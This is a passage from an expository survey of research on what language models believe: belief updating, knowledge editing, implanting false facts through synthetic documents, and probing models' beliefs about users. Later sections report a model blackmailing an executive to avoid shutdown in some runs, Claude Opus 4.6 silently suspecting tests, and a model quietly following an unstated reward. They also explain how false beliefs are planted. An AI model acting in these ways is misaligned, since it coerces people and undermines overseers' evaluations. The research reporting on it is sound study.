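summed over the possible answers *a*, with the later probabilities *p*ₖ held fixed as the target. Both remedies reduced the drift, and the combination worked best.

The other benefits were mixed. On a test of common sense, asking the model once gave 78% accuracy. Repeated answering lowered this to 50%, and adding five seed answers restored it to 78%. Combining fine-tuning with five seeds reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on that test from 0.107 to 0.067, but on a science test, fine-tuning with one seed increased the gap from 0.125 to 0.194.

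Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient. An agent that ignored all evidence would also have this property, because its credences would never change.

### When support is withdrawn

A model should drop a conclusion when its support is retracted, unless something else still supports it. In 2024 Bryan Wilie and colleagues published Belief-R, which tests whether a model revises or keeps its conclusion as appropriate when given new premises. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested what happens when a premise is retracted in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*

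In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Suppose A has a score of 7, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer is still B, but now because B has the highest score. In a matched version, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

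Park and colleagues gave this task and three others to ten open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. bAbI involves keeping track of changes in short stories, while FOLIO and ProofWriter involve logical inference. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the results after brief written reasoning in brackets:

| Task | Before the retraction | After, if the answer should stay | After, if the answer should change |
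|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 (74.5) | 93.1 (91.8) |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 (79.8) | 56.4 (80.1) |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 (53.5) | 81.3 (80.9) |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 (41.2) | 42.3 (58.4) |

On the priority task, models mostly gave up too much after the retraction, even though the retracted claim was still in the prompt. They treated the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against B, which in AGM terms confuses contraction with revision. In some of their written reasoning, they dropped the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two.

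The models varied widely around these averages. Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in only 17.1% of the cases where it should have, and changed its answer correctly in all the cases that required a change, which is close to always changing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.1% and 96.8% on the same two measures.

The models may treat a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, as a person might. Park and colleagues told five of the models to judge independently, without assuming that the answer should change. When the answer should stay the same, this instruction raised accuracy by 9.4 points on the priority task, but by only 1.8 points on average across the four tasks, so the hint can't be the whole explanation.

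Fine-tuning worked much better. On the logic and story tasks, training on a task raised scores by 32 to 53 points on average for questions whose answers should stay the same. Training only on the priority task raised those scores by 2 to 6 points. The models may have learned the pattern of each task without learning to look for the support an answer still has.

### Updating over many rounds

Short tests can miss problems that develop over a long interaction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested models in repeated games where they had to work out hidden facts, such as what type of opponent they were facing. It compared the models' stated beliefs with the predictions of linear probes trained to identify the hidden facts from the models' activations. The probes were more accurate for four of the five facts compared.

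A probe might infer the opponent's type itself instead of reading it from the model, a possibility also debated for Othello-GPT. The researchers checked this by training a classifier of the same kind on the raw game information. Its accuracy at identifying the opponent's type stayed close to chance, so the model must have done most of the inference.

The researchers compared changes in the model's odds with the changes Bayes' rule requires. Suppose one type of opponent plays action A 80% of the time and another type plays it 40% of the time. After the model sees A, its odds in favour of the first type should double, so the logarithm of the odds should rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers calculated the correlation between the actual and correct changes in log odds across many games. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced this measure, the Bayesian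 Coherence Coefficient, to compare models of different sizes. A correlation doesn't show whether the updates are large enough, so the researchers also measured the slope of the actual changes against the correct ones. A model whose log odds always moved by half the correct amount would have a perfect correlation but a slope of 0.5.

In early rounds, the beliefs read from activations followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated beliefs did. Both followed it less closely as the games went on. The coefficient for the internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in simple two-action games, and by the third turn in a poker game and a word game with a secret impostor. In the two-action games, the slope for Llama 3.1 70B started near 1 and then dropped, which means the model reacted too little to later evidence.

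In round 15, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to read from the model's activations, and the middle ones were the hardest. An opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and the end and cheating in between.

The coefficient compares each change with the evidence from that round, so its decline means that new updates are increasingly wrong, not that correct updates are being lost.

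### Shifts that may or may not be mistakes

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) studies longer-term changes by comparing a model's responses with and without a long preceding context. It measures both the beliefs the model states and the actions it takes when it has a choice of tools. The context may be another agent's attempt to persuade the model, or material the model has read while doing research.

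A model should revise its beliefs when given good evidence, so a shift of this kind isn't necessarily an error. To judge whether it is, we need to know how strong the evidence in the text was. The conversation about chakras that reversed Gemma's truth probes is easier to judge, because it contained no evidence about chakras.

In *Lost with a Map* (2026), Dokme and Heck studied a simpler kind of change, in which a user revises a request and it is clear which version is current. They gave eight models dialogues about topics such as hotels and restaurants. After a user changed a detail, probes applied where the values were first mentioned could still identify the old value with 87% to 90% accuracy and the new one with 89% to 94%. Later tokens can't alter the activations at earlier ones, so the old value remains and the model has to work out which value applies each time it acts.

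Dokme and Heck tested which mention a model was relying on by blocking its attention to the old or the new one and measuring how far its preference between the two values moved. Right after the change, all eight models relied more on the new mention. Four turns later, four models relied more on the old mention, and the other four showed no clear difference.

This is the most direct evidence of a correct update that is later lost, though it isn't conclusive. By then a model may have copied the new value to other positions, which would make the original mention less important. But the old mention did cause some mistakes. Hiding it corrected 17 of the 28 answers (61%) in which Qwen 7B had used an outdated value, and 47 of 121 (39%) for Llama 8B. Hiding random or unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%.

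### Right beliefs that don't reach the action

In the strategic games, models often had the information they needed to play better but didn't use it. The researchers worked out the best move given the beliefs read from each model's activations. In about 95% of the two-action games, that move would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama 3.1 70B, these moves would have achieved 96% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's strategy.

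Part of the reason was the model's preference for the letter A. It often chose the best action with a probability above 0.9 when that action was labelled A, but with a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably improve the results. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

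Updating beliefs rationally and acting on them are separate abilities. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision-maker can act faithfully on probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. A forecaster with consistent probabilities can also ignore them when making decisions.

Dokme and Heck tried to sort ordinary mistakes by cause. They looked at 687 cases in which Qwen 7B left something the user had asked for, such as the area of a hotel, out of a database search. In 197 cases, the activations indicated that the user had specified an area and the model favoured the right one, but the model didn't act on this belief and left the area out of the search. In 38 cases the model favoured the wrong value, and in 230 the activations gave no sign that the user had specified anything. The remaining 222 were unclear.

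They then added only the name of the missing field, for example "area", and let the model fill in the rest. This corrected 93% of the cases in which the model had favoured the right value and 13% of those in which it had favoured a wrong one. Some of this difference arises because the researchers had also used the field name when sorting the cases. The cases with no sign of the request in the activations are a fairer test, and the prompt corrected 48% of them. For Llama 8B, the corresponding figures were 49%, 4% and 13%, so a reminder may not be enough even when a model favours the right value.

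## Can a belief stored in the weights be changed along with its consequences?

A correction given in a prompt doesn't carry over to new conversations. If a company replaces its chief executive after a model's training ends, the model starts every new conversation with the old belief, because that belief is stored in its weights. Retraining the whole model to fix one fact would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing methods, which change a stored fact by altering the model's weights.

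Changing a stored fact is easier than changing everything that depends on it. If you hear that a friend has moved from Rome to Oslo, you also expect her to need a warmer coat. An edited model may name the new city when asked where she lives but still recommend restaurants in Rome.

### Facts as entries in a table

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing and used it to decide where to edit GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Across 1,000 factual statements, scrambling the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and little came from attention.

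The researchers therefore treated part of a feed-forward layer as a table of facts. Such a layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, *W*. The input to *W* is the key, *k*, and the output is the value, *v* = *Wk*. When the model processes "The Space Needle", the key at the last token identifies the tower. The value adds what the model has learned about the tower to the residual stream, including that it is in Seattle.

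Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), makes the same key retrieve a different value. Suppose an experimenter wants to move the Space Needle to Paris. The first step is to calculate *k* by averaging the tower's key over short random texts that end with its name. The second is to search for a new value, *v*′, that makes the model say the tower is in Paris but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". This second condition is there to stop the tower from turning into something else. The experimenter then replaces *W* with

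*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / [(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*]

Here *C* describes which directions keys usually take, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank-one" means. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*′. For any other key *m*, the output changes by

(*v*′ − *Wk*) × (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*m* / [(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*]

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's key and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with it in this sense. If it is 0.3 for another Seattle landmark, 30% of the change intended for the Space Needle also reaches that landmark. The matrix *C*⁻¹ limits this spillover by giving less weight to directions that many keys share.

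On a standard test, ROME raised the model's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%. But an edit works in only one direction. A question about famous towers in Seattle doesn't contain the name "Space Needle", so it doesn't use the edited key, and the model can still give the old answer.

Two later methods build on ROME. MEMIT edits many facts at once by combining their keys and required changes into matrices, and it spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit adds protection for other facts by multiplying the update Δ by a matrix *P* that cancels the keys of a sample of existing knowledge. If *k*₀ is a protected key, then *Pk*₀ = 0, so (*W* + Δ*P*)*k*₀ = *Wk*₀ and the model retrieves the same value as before.

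In practice the protection is incomplete. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) used AlphaEdit to change 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time. The model gave the new answer for 97.3% of the edited facts, but it kept its original answer to only 31.0% of the questions about other facts. One reason is that a key contains features many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. The paper's own method removes these shared features from the key and restricts the change in value to two directions. It preserved 74.2% of the other answers and made the edits at least as reliably as AlphaEdit.

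In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues questioned the reasoning behind ROME when they found that where causal tracing locates a fact doesn't show which layer is best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model had stored the original fact. The new value may override the old answer before it reaches the output.

### A new sibling for Prince

Early tests of editing checked whether the model gave the new answer, including to reworded questions, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that a test should also cover an edit's consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits with questions about related facts. One edit gives the musician Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe.

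The table shows what each of the six tests requires in this case. The scores are the shares of correct answers that Park, Kim and Jo found for 100 edits about well-known subjects, each made separately:

| Test | What should be true after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas has Prince as a sibling | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Combining the edit with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | 0.26 | 0.48 |
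| Reaching the edit through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has Nicholas as a sibling | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same as before | 0.22 | 0.60 |

AlphaEdit did perfectly on other names for the subject and on keeping existing siblings, but badly on what follows from the edit. The key-value account could explain why. A question about Nicholas starts from Nicholas's key, which the edit didn't change. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't name Prince, and the model may not identify him until after the edited layers.

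These scores are imprecise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which also tested 100 such edits, notes that only some of them come with questions on logical generalisation. Some questions are also too easy. According to *PropMEND* (2025), the answers to 31.9% of the questions about consequences in its test set appear word for word in the edit, so a model could simply copy them. The question about Nicholas's sibling can also be answered this way, since the answer is "Prince". *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest category, though here both methods did even worse when they had to reach the edit through another subject.

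Some recent figures are much better, but they come from tests that edited related facts along with the main one, so the model didn't have to work out all the consequences itself. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, report logical generalisation of 60.5% for AlphaEdit and 58.3% for MEMIT in Llama 3 8B under these conditions. Their own method, which plans the edits jointly, reached 72.1%. On GPT-J, the five existing methods they compared updated an average of 63% of the related facts that should have changed, but damaged an average of 65% of those that should have stayed the same.

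Adding the consequences by hand also requires knowing what they are. In 2024 Hase and colleagues argued that the right consequences of an edit are often undefined. An edit that gives Prince a new sibling, for example, doesn't specify whether they share both parents or only one. The AGM theory has the same gap, since a request to change one fact doesn't include a ranking of the others.

Cohen and colleagues got better results on the RippleEdits benchmark by stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, than by using any of the three editing methods they tested. However, a model can answer in line with a prompt without believing it, and RippleEdits wasn't designed to detect that.

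### How deep does an implanted belief go?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish belief from repetition. It defines belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. It measures depth by generality (whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it), robustness (whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument) and internal similarity (whether the activations for the fact resemble those for true statements).

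They tested 24 false facts of four kinds. The easiest to implant were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The second kind contradicted reports of recent events. One said that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. "Subtle" falsehoods were plausible technical claims, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

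For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The description can specify consequences that the fact alone leaves undefined. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same.

They then tried to implant each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they turned the description into a series of one-sentence edits. The third method was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. They generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents for each fact and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

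### Ovens, bakeries and arguments

One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentions baking cakes at 450°F, but the model's answers should change if it believes the false fact. Prompting and synthetic documents passed such tests for most facts. AlphaEdit failed them, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

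The two successful methods performed differently in the robustness tests. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model that it was true.

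As a check, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that the fact was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, so the models trained on documents were probably doing more than pretending.

Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, trained to believe six of the facts one at a time, believed them at about the same rate when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens. In one case it wrote that most recipes recommend 350°F and still chose 450°F. It changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their beliefs, so a model trained to do so might behave differently.

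The first test of internal similarity used a truth probe trained on general knowledge. The probe tended to classify both prompted and trained-in falsehoods as true, except the egregious ones, and the facts they replaced as false. Yet it was the prompted beliefs that collapsed under scrutiny. This supports the earlier suspicion that such probes partly detect the answer a context calls for.

In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on every topic except one, then tested them on the remaining topic. These probes had a good chance of finding any single direction in the activations that marked the implanted falsehoods as false. They caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood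 this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may respond to some quirk of the generated documents. For instance, the documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did.

### Why gravity was harder than golf

Belief in blatant falsehoods remained fragile even after models were trained on documents that asserted them. One model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

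This is probably because no set of documents covers everything such a claim contradicts. The model's weights still hold what it learned about orbits, tides and the history of physics from a huge amount of other text, and asking it for criticism can bring that knowledge up. A golfer's decision in 2022 is connected to far less of what the model knows.

Two results fit this explanation. The higher the probability the model gave the false answer before training, the better the implant worked, with an R² of nearly 0.6 on most measures. Egregiously false facts needed more varied material. For one of them, with the same total amount of training, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the rate of belief on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%. Such a cut didn't reduce belief in the more plausible facts.

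Training on paraphrases of a single description was enough for the model to answer direct questions, but training on documents generated from many different prompts made it much better at applying the fact elsewhere. So the consequences seem to spread when the model is trained on the fact in many settings, whereas ROME and its successors change how the model responds to one key.

It made no clear difference whether the documents attributed their claims to respected institutions, invented ones or nobody. But the source did matter when Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues put false claims in Gemma's prompt. The two studies used different models and methods, but the comparison suggests that a stored belief can become deep without the model having evaluated the evidence for it.

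### The same depth from a prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these with a single training run that would work for any fact. For each of thousands of facts, they put the fact inside a special tag in the system prompt and followed it with a document that assumed the fact was true. They wanted the model to believe any new fact placed in the tag as if it had learned it in pretraining.

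On simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training, Qwen3-8B's rate of belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 other facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Counting only answers that never cited the prompt as the source, the rate was about 0.54 with 100 training facts and 0.76 with 4,000. For most kinds of fact, the trained model also did nearly as well on indirect consequences and numerical estimates as a model trained on documents about the single fact being tested.

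The beliefs were weaker when a user challenged them. In one test, the user objected twice and claimed to have checked authoritative sources. After these objections, the original model asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt raised the trained model's rate to 55%. Models trained on a single fact resisted the objections better.

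With this reward, the model may have learned to hide where the fact came from without believing it any more than before. So Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the lens's top ten words at the end of the tag were ones such as "false" and "wrong". The original model averaged 0.53 of these words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. After training on the documents, and before any reinforcement learning, the average was 0.01 for both.

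Part of this change was a general loss of scepticism. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The method also worked less well in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time did it do so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag.

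One reason to implant beliefs is to test how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Sutradhar and Roger tried this with a scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The 27-billion-parameter model blackmailed him in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when the tag stated that the situation was real. The difference is too small to show an effect, and the model had rarely suspected a test even without the added fact.

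### The price of a deep edit

The models trained on synthetic documents are some of the best evidence that language models have stored beliefs. An interpretationist can point out that the false fact predicts what the model does in tasks that never mention it, even when the model is pressed to drop it. A representationalist can point out that, for the most plausible false facts, the probes couldn't distinguish the model's internal states from those for true statements. As far as behaviour can show, these beliefs also do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, because the model relies on them when it writes code or makes estimates. They fail on accuracy because the experimenters chose them to be false.

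They also show that a belief can be deep in some situations and absent in others. For example, the gravity model's answer to whether gravity follows an inverse cube law varied with the situation.

The 40,000 documents for one fact, at about 500 tokens each, total 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per fact to generate them with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. Belief typically began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more plausible facts needed fewer.

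The training can also make a model bring up the fact where it doesn't belong. One of the implanted facts was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had shown strong results in trials and won unanimous approval. When asked how regulators generally evaluate drugs for rare nerve diseases, the model cited Relyvrio as an example. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this tendency. So did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict, which taught it to associate the topic with the marker. Even with both measures, the model mentioned the topic somewhat more often than before.

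Sutradhar and Roger found that teaching models a false fact through synthetic documents also made them much more willing to believe that invented things exist. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the Ondari River and a mineral called orrenite. The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. In 25 models that had each learned one false fact this way, the average was 0.343. The gap between the average probabilities for real and invented things was 0.938 in the original model, 0.620 in these 25, and 0.842 in the model trained to believe facts in a tag. All the models remained about 95% confident that the real things were real, so the gap shrank because they gave the invented things higher probabilities.

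## What does a model believe about its user?

The beliefs a model forms by itself about its user are harder to check than an implanted false fact, because researchers don't know in advance which beliefs to look for. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the model gives the rate for the euro, it has probably inferred that the user is French. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) gives this as an example of a user model, which is what a language model has inferred about its user.

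A probe for a model's beliefs about its user should be checked against what the model believes, not against a survey of where the user is really from. If the model takes a Canadian tourist to be French, a probe that reads "French" from the activations has correctly identified the model's belief, even though that belief is false.

Choi and colleagues therefore compared their readings with the model's "revealed belief", inferred from its later behaviour. They continued the conversation with a question such as where to renew a driving licence, collected several replies, and had another model judge what assumption about the user each reply reflected. They also trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. On real conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder's answers matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the revealed belief 73% of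 the time. This suggests that the decoder detects Llama's assumptions about the user, even when they are wrong.

The follow-up question can distort the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests that worked for gender, a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary, and none that worked for other traits.

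Asking the model about its user is less reliable than probing its activations. When asked directly, Llama guessed the user's gender correctly 56% of the time. In *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a small study of Llama-3.2-3B, some probes read the user's age group from the activations with 95% accuracy. If an adult took over the conversation from a child without saying so, the probes' reading changed within two turns on average. But when asked for the user's age group, the model nearly always answered "child".

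A user model can also include what the user believes. In *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), simulated users implied that they accepted, rejected or were unsure about a claim, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. After three to six turns on other topics, a probe on Qwen3-8B still identified the user's view 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a classifier that used only the words. Blocking attention to the user's first message reduced the probe's accuracy to about 39%, compared with 33% for guessing. The model seems to look up the user's belief when needed, much as the lookback mechanism retrieves the beliefs of characters in stories. Steering failed to change the belief that the model attributed to the user.

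### Belief Self-Distillation

In 2024 researchers built a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot had inferred about them, such as their age and gender, and let them change those inferences. The dashboard relied on linear probes trained on conversations that another language model had written for invented users.

Probes trained on artificial examples may not work on real conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Part of the drop may have come from scoring the probes against the trait given in the cue in the first test, but against the model's own belief in the second.

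Their alternative, Belief Self-Distillation, uses the model's own answers as the training target. After each conversation, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income, emotional state and intent. They vary the wording, rotate the options and average the model's probabilities, because models tend to favour certain answer positions. The averaged probabilities for income might be 0.7 for middle, 0.2 for low and 0.1 for high.

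They then try to fit these beliefs into a small vector. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads only the conversation. The researchers take its activations *h* at the last token, in one chosen layer, and compress them with a matrix *A*:

*v* = *A h*

Here *h* contains 4,096 numbers and *v*, the user vector, contains 128. A second copy, the student, gets a question about the user but never sees the conversation. A matrix *B* adds the user vector to the student's activations *s*:

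*s*′ = *s* + *B v*

Training keeps the weights of both copies fixed and adjusts only *A* and *B* to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target probabilities and the student's. The student receives no information about the conversation except *v*, so it can match the target only if *v* contains what the model inferred about the user.

Holmov and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 50,000 real chats and adversarial prompts. They trained probes to read beliefs from the user vector, and these scored within 4% of probes trained on all 4,096 numbers.

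The method changes a belief, for example from male to female, by subtracting the average vector for users the model takes to be male from the average for those it takes to be female, then adding the difference to the model's activations through *B*. In Llama, this changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute. Applying the same procedure to the full activations changed 21%, and adding a random vector changed 13%. The method also beat ordinary steering in the other two models, though by less. In some examples, the edit changed the protagonist of a story or the choice of a film.

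The edits were not very precise. When the researchers targeted one attribute in Llama, the model's answers about the other 12 changed 37% of the time. Some of these changes could be reasonable, since a model that associates gender with income should revise both together. The changes could also mean that the vector combines beliefs that the model represents separately.

Most of each user vector was shared across users. Decoding the average vector gave a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. Only the good intentions were decoded with high confidence (0.98). The inferred intent affects whether a model refuses a request, though the request itself matters too.

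A multiple-choice question always gets an answer, even if the model had formed no view of the user's income beforehand. The target may therefore contain beliefs that the model formed only because it was asked. Choi and colleagues' revealed beliefs are less prone to this problem because they come from ordinary tasks, but they are much harder to collect.

### Knowing what the user wants

To reply well, a model also has to work out what the user wants from a particular message. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe users who had written about personal problems and conflicts. The most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". The researchers also trained probes on such assumptions and could use the resulting directions to steer how readily a model took the user's side.

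People in the study expected objective information more often from an AI than from another person asked the same question. Models learn mostly from conversations between people, so they may overestimate how often users want reassurance. Steering a model towards "the user is seeking objectivity" unexpectedly made it more sycophantic, so a direction's label may be a poor guide to its effect.

A model can also recognise what the user wants and still give the wrong kind of reply. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages end with the same words, but the sender who wants recognition opens by saying they are proud of it, and the sender who wants criticism opens by saying they would "rather hear the flaws now".

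Kwon trained a probe on the activations just before the reply and tested it on openings with wording it hadn't seen. The probe identified the sender's intent perfectly in six models from four families. A classifier that used only the words scored 0.48, no better than guessing. When the sender only implied the intent, for example by calling the object a birthday present or part of a portfolio, the probe scored 0.87 to 0.95 and the word-only classifier scored 0.65.

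Yet Qwen2.5-3B gave the recognition the sender wanted only 65% of the time, and otherwise offered unsolicited feedback. Steering along a direction for the sender's intent raised the figure to 98%, and an explicit instruction raised it to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also had this gap, at 60% and 57%, but the other three models did not. They followed the wish 82% to 93% of the time without help.

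To find where the gap arises, Kwon compared how well a probe could read the intent at each layer with how well steering at that layer worked. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers:

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Wish honoured when steering at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 33 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The intent is fully readable at layer 24, but steering there barely improves on the original 0.65. Steering at layer 28 works every time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intent also became readable before steering worked, though the change was more gradual. One explanation is that earlier layers compute the intent and only later layers determine whether the reply uses it. But Kwon points out that many features become readable before steering on them works, including features that models do use. The order is consistent with the explanation,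 but can't establish it without a comparison with one of those features.

Steering was also imprecise, and in the two smaller Qwen models it removed most of the criticism from replies to people who had asked for criticism. The clearest finding is that a probe can detect the user's intent even in models whose replies often don't reflect it. This resembles the hotel searches in which Qwen 7B favoured the right area but left it out of the search.

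### Turning activations into text

All these methods except the open-ended descriptions require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that doesn't. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector *h* and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to the original. The researchers measure success as

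1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude.

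The descriptions can include traits of the user, such as gender or occupation. They were most useful for explaining a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to have inferred from very weak cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected that in some training examples the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

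The descriptions also indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. In a version of the blackmail scenario described earlier, the model's written reasoning didn't mention a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers checked the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of them indicated awareness of a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, none of the model's responses mentioned a suspicion of being tested.

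### Checking the descriptions

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked their measure of this belief by changing conditions that should affect it. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one, though some of the drops were small enough to be noise.

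Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model by the difference between the two results. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably worked by changing what the model took to be rewarded. However, small changes to the prompt could change the model's answer even without steering.

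Individual descriptions often contain false details. One got the Korean dynasty in the text right but named a specific historical source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were more often true. But the researchers could measure this only for claims about the text, because they had no correct answers against which to check claims about what the model was thinking.

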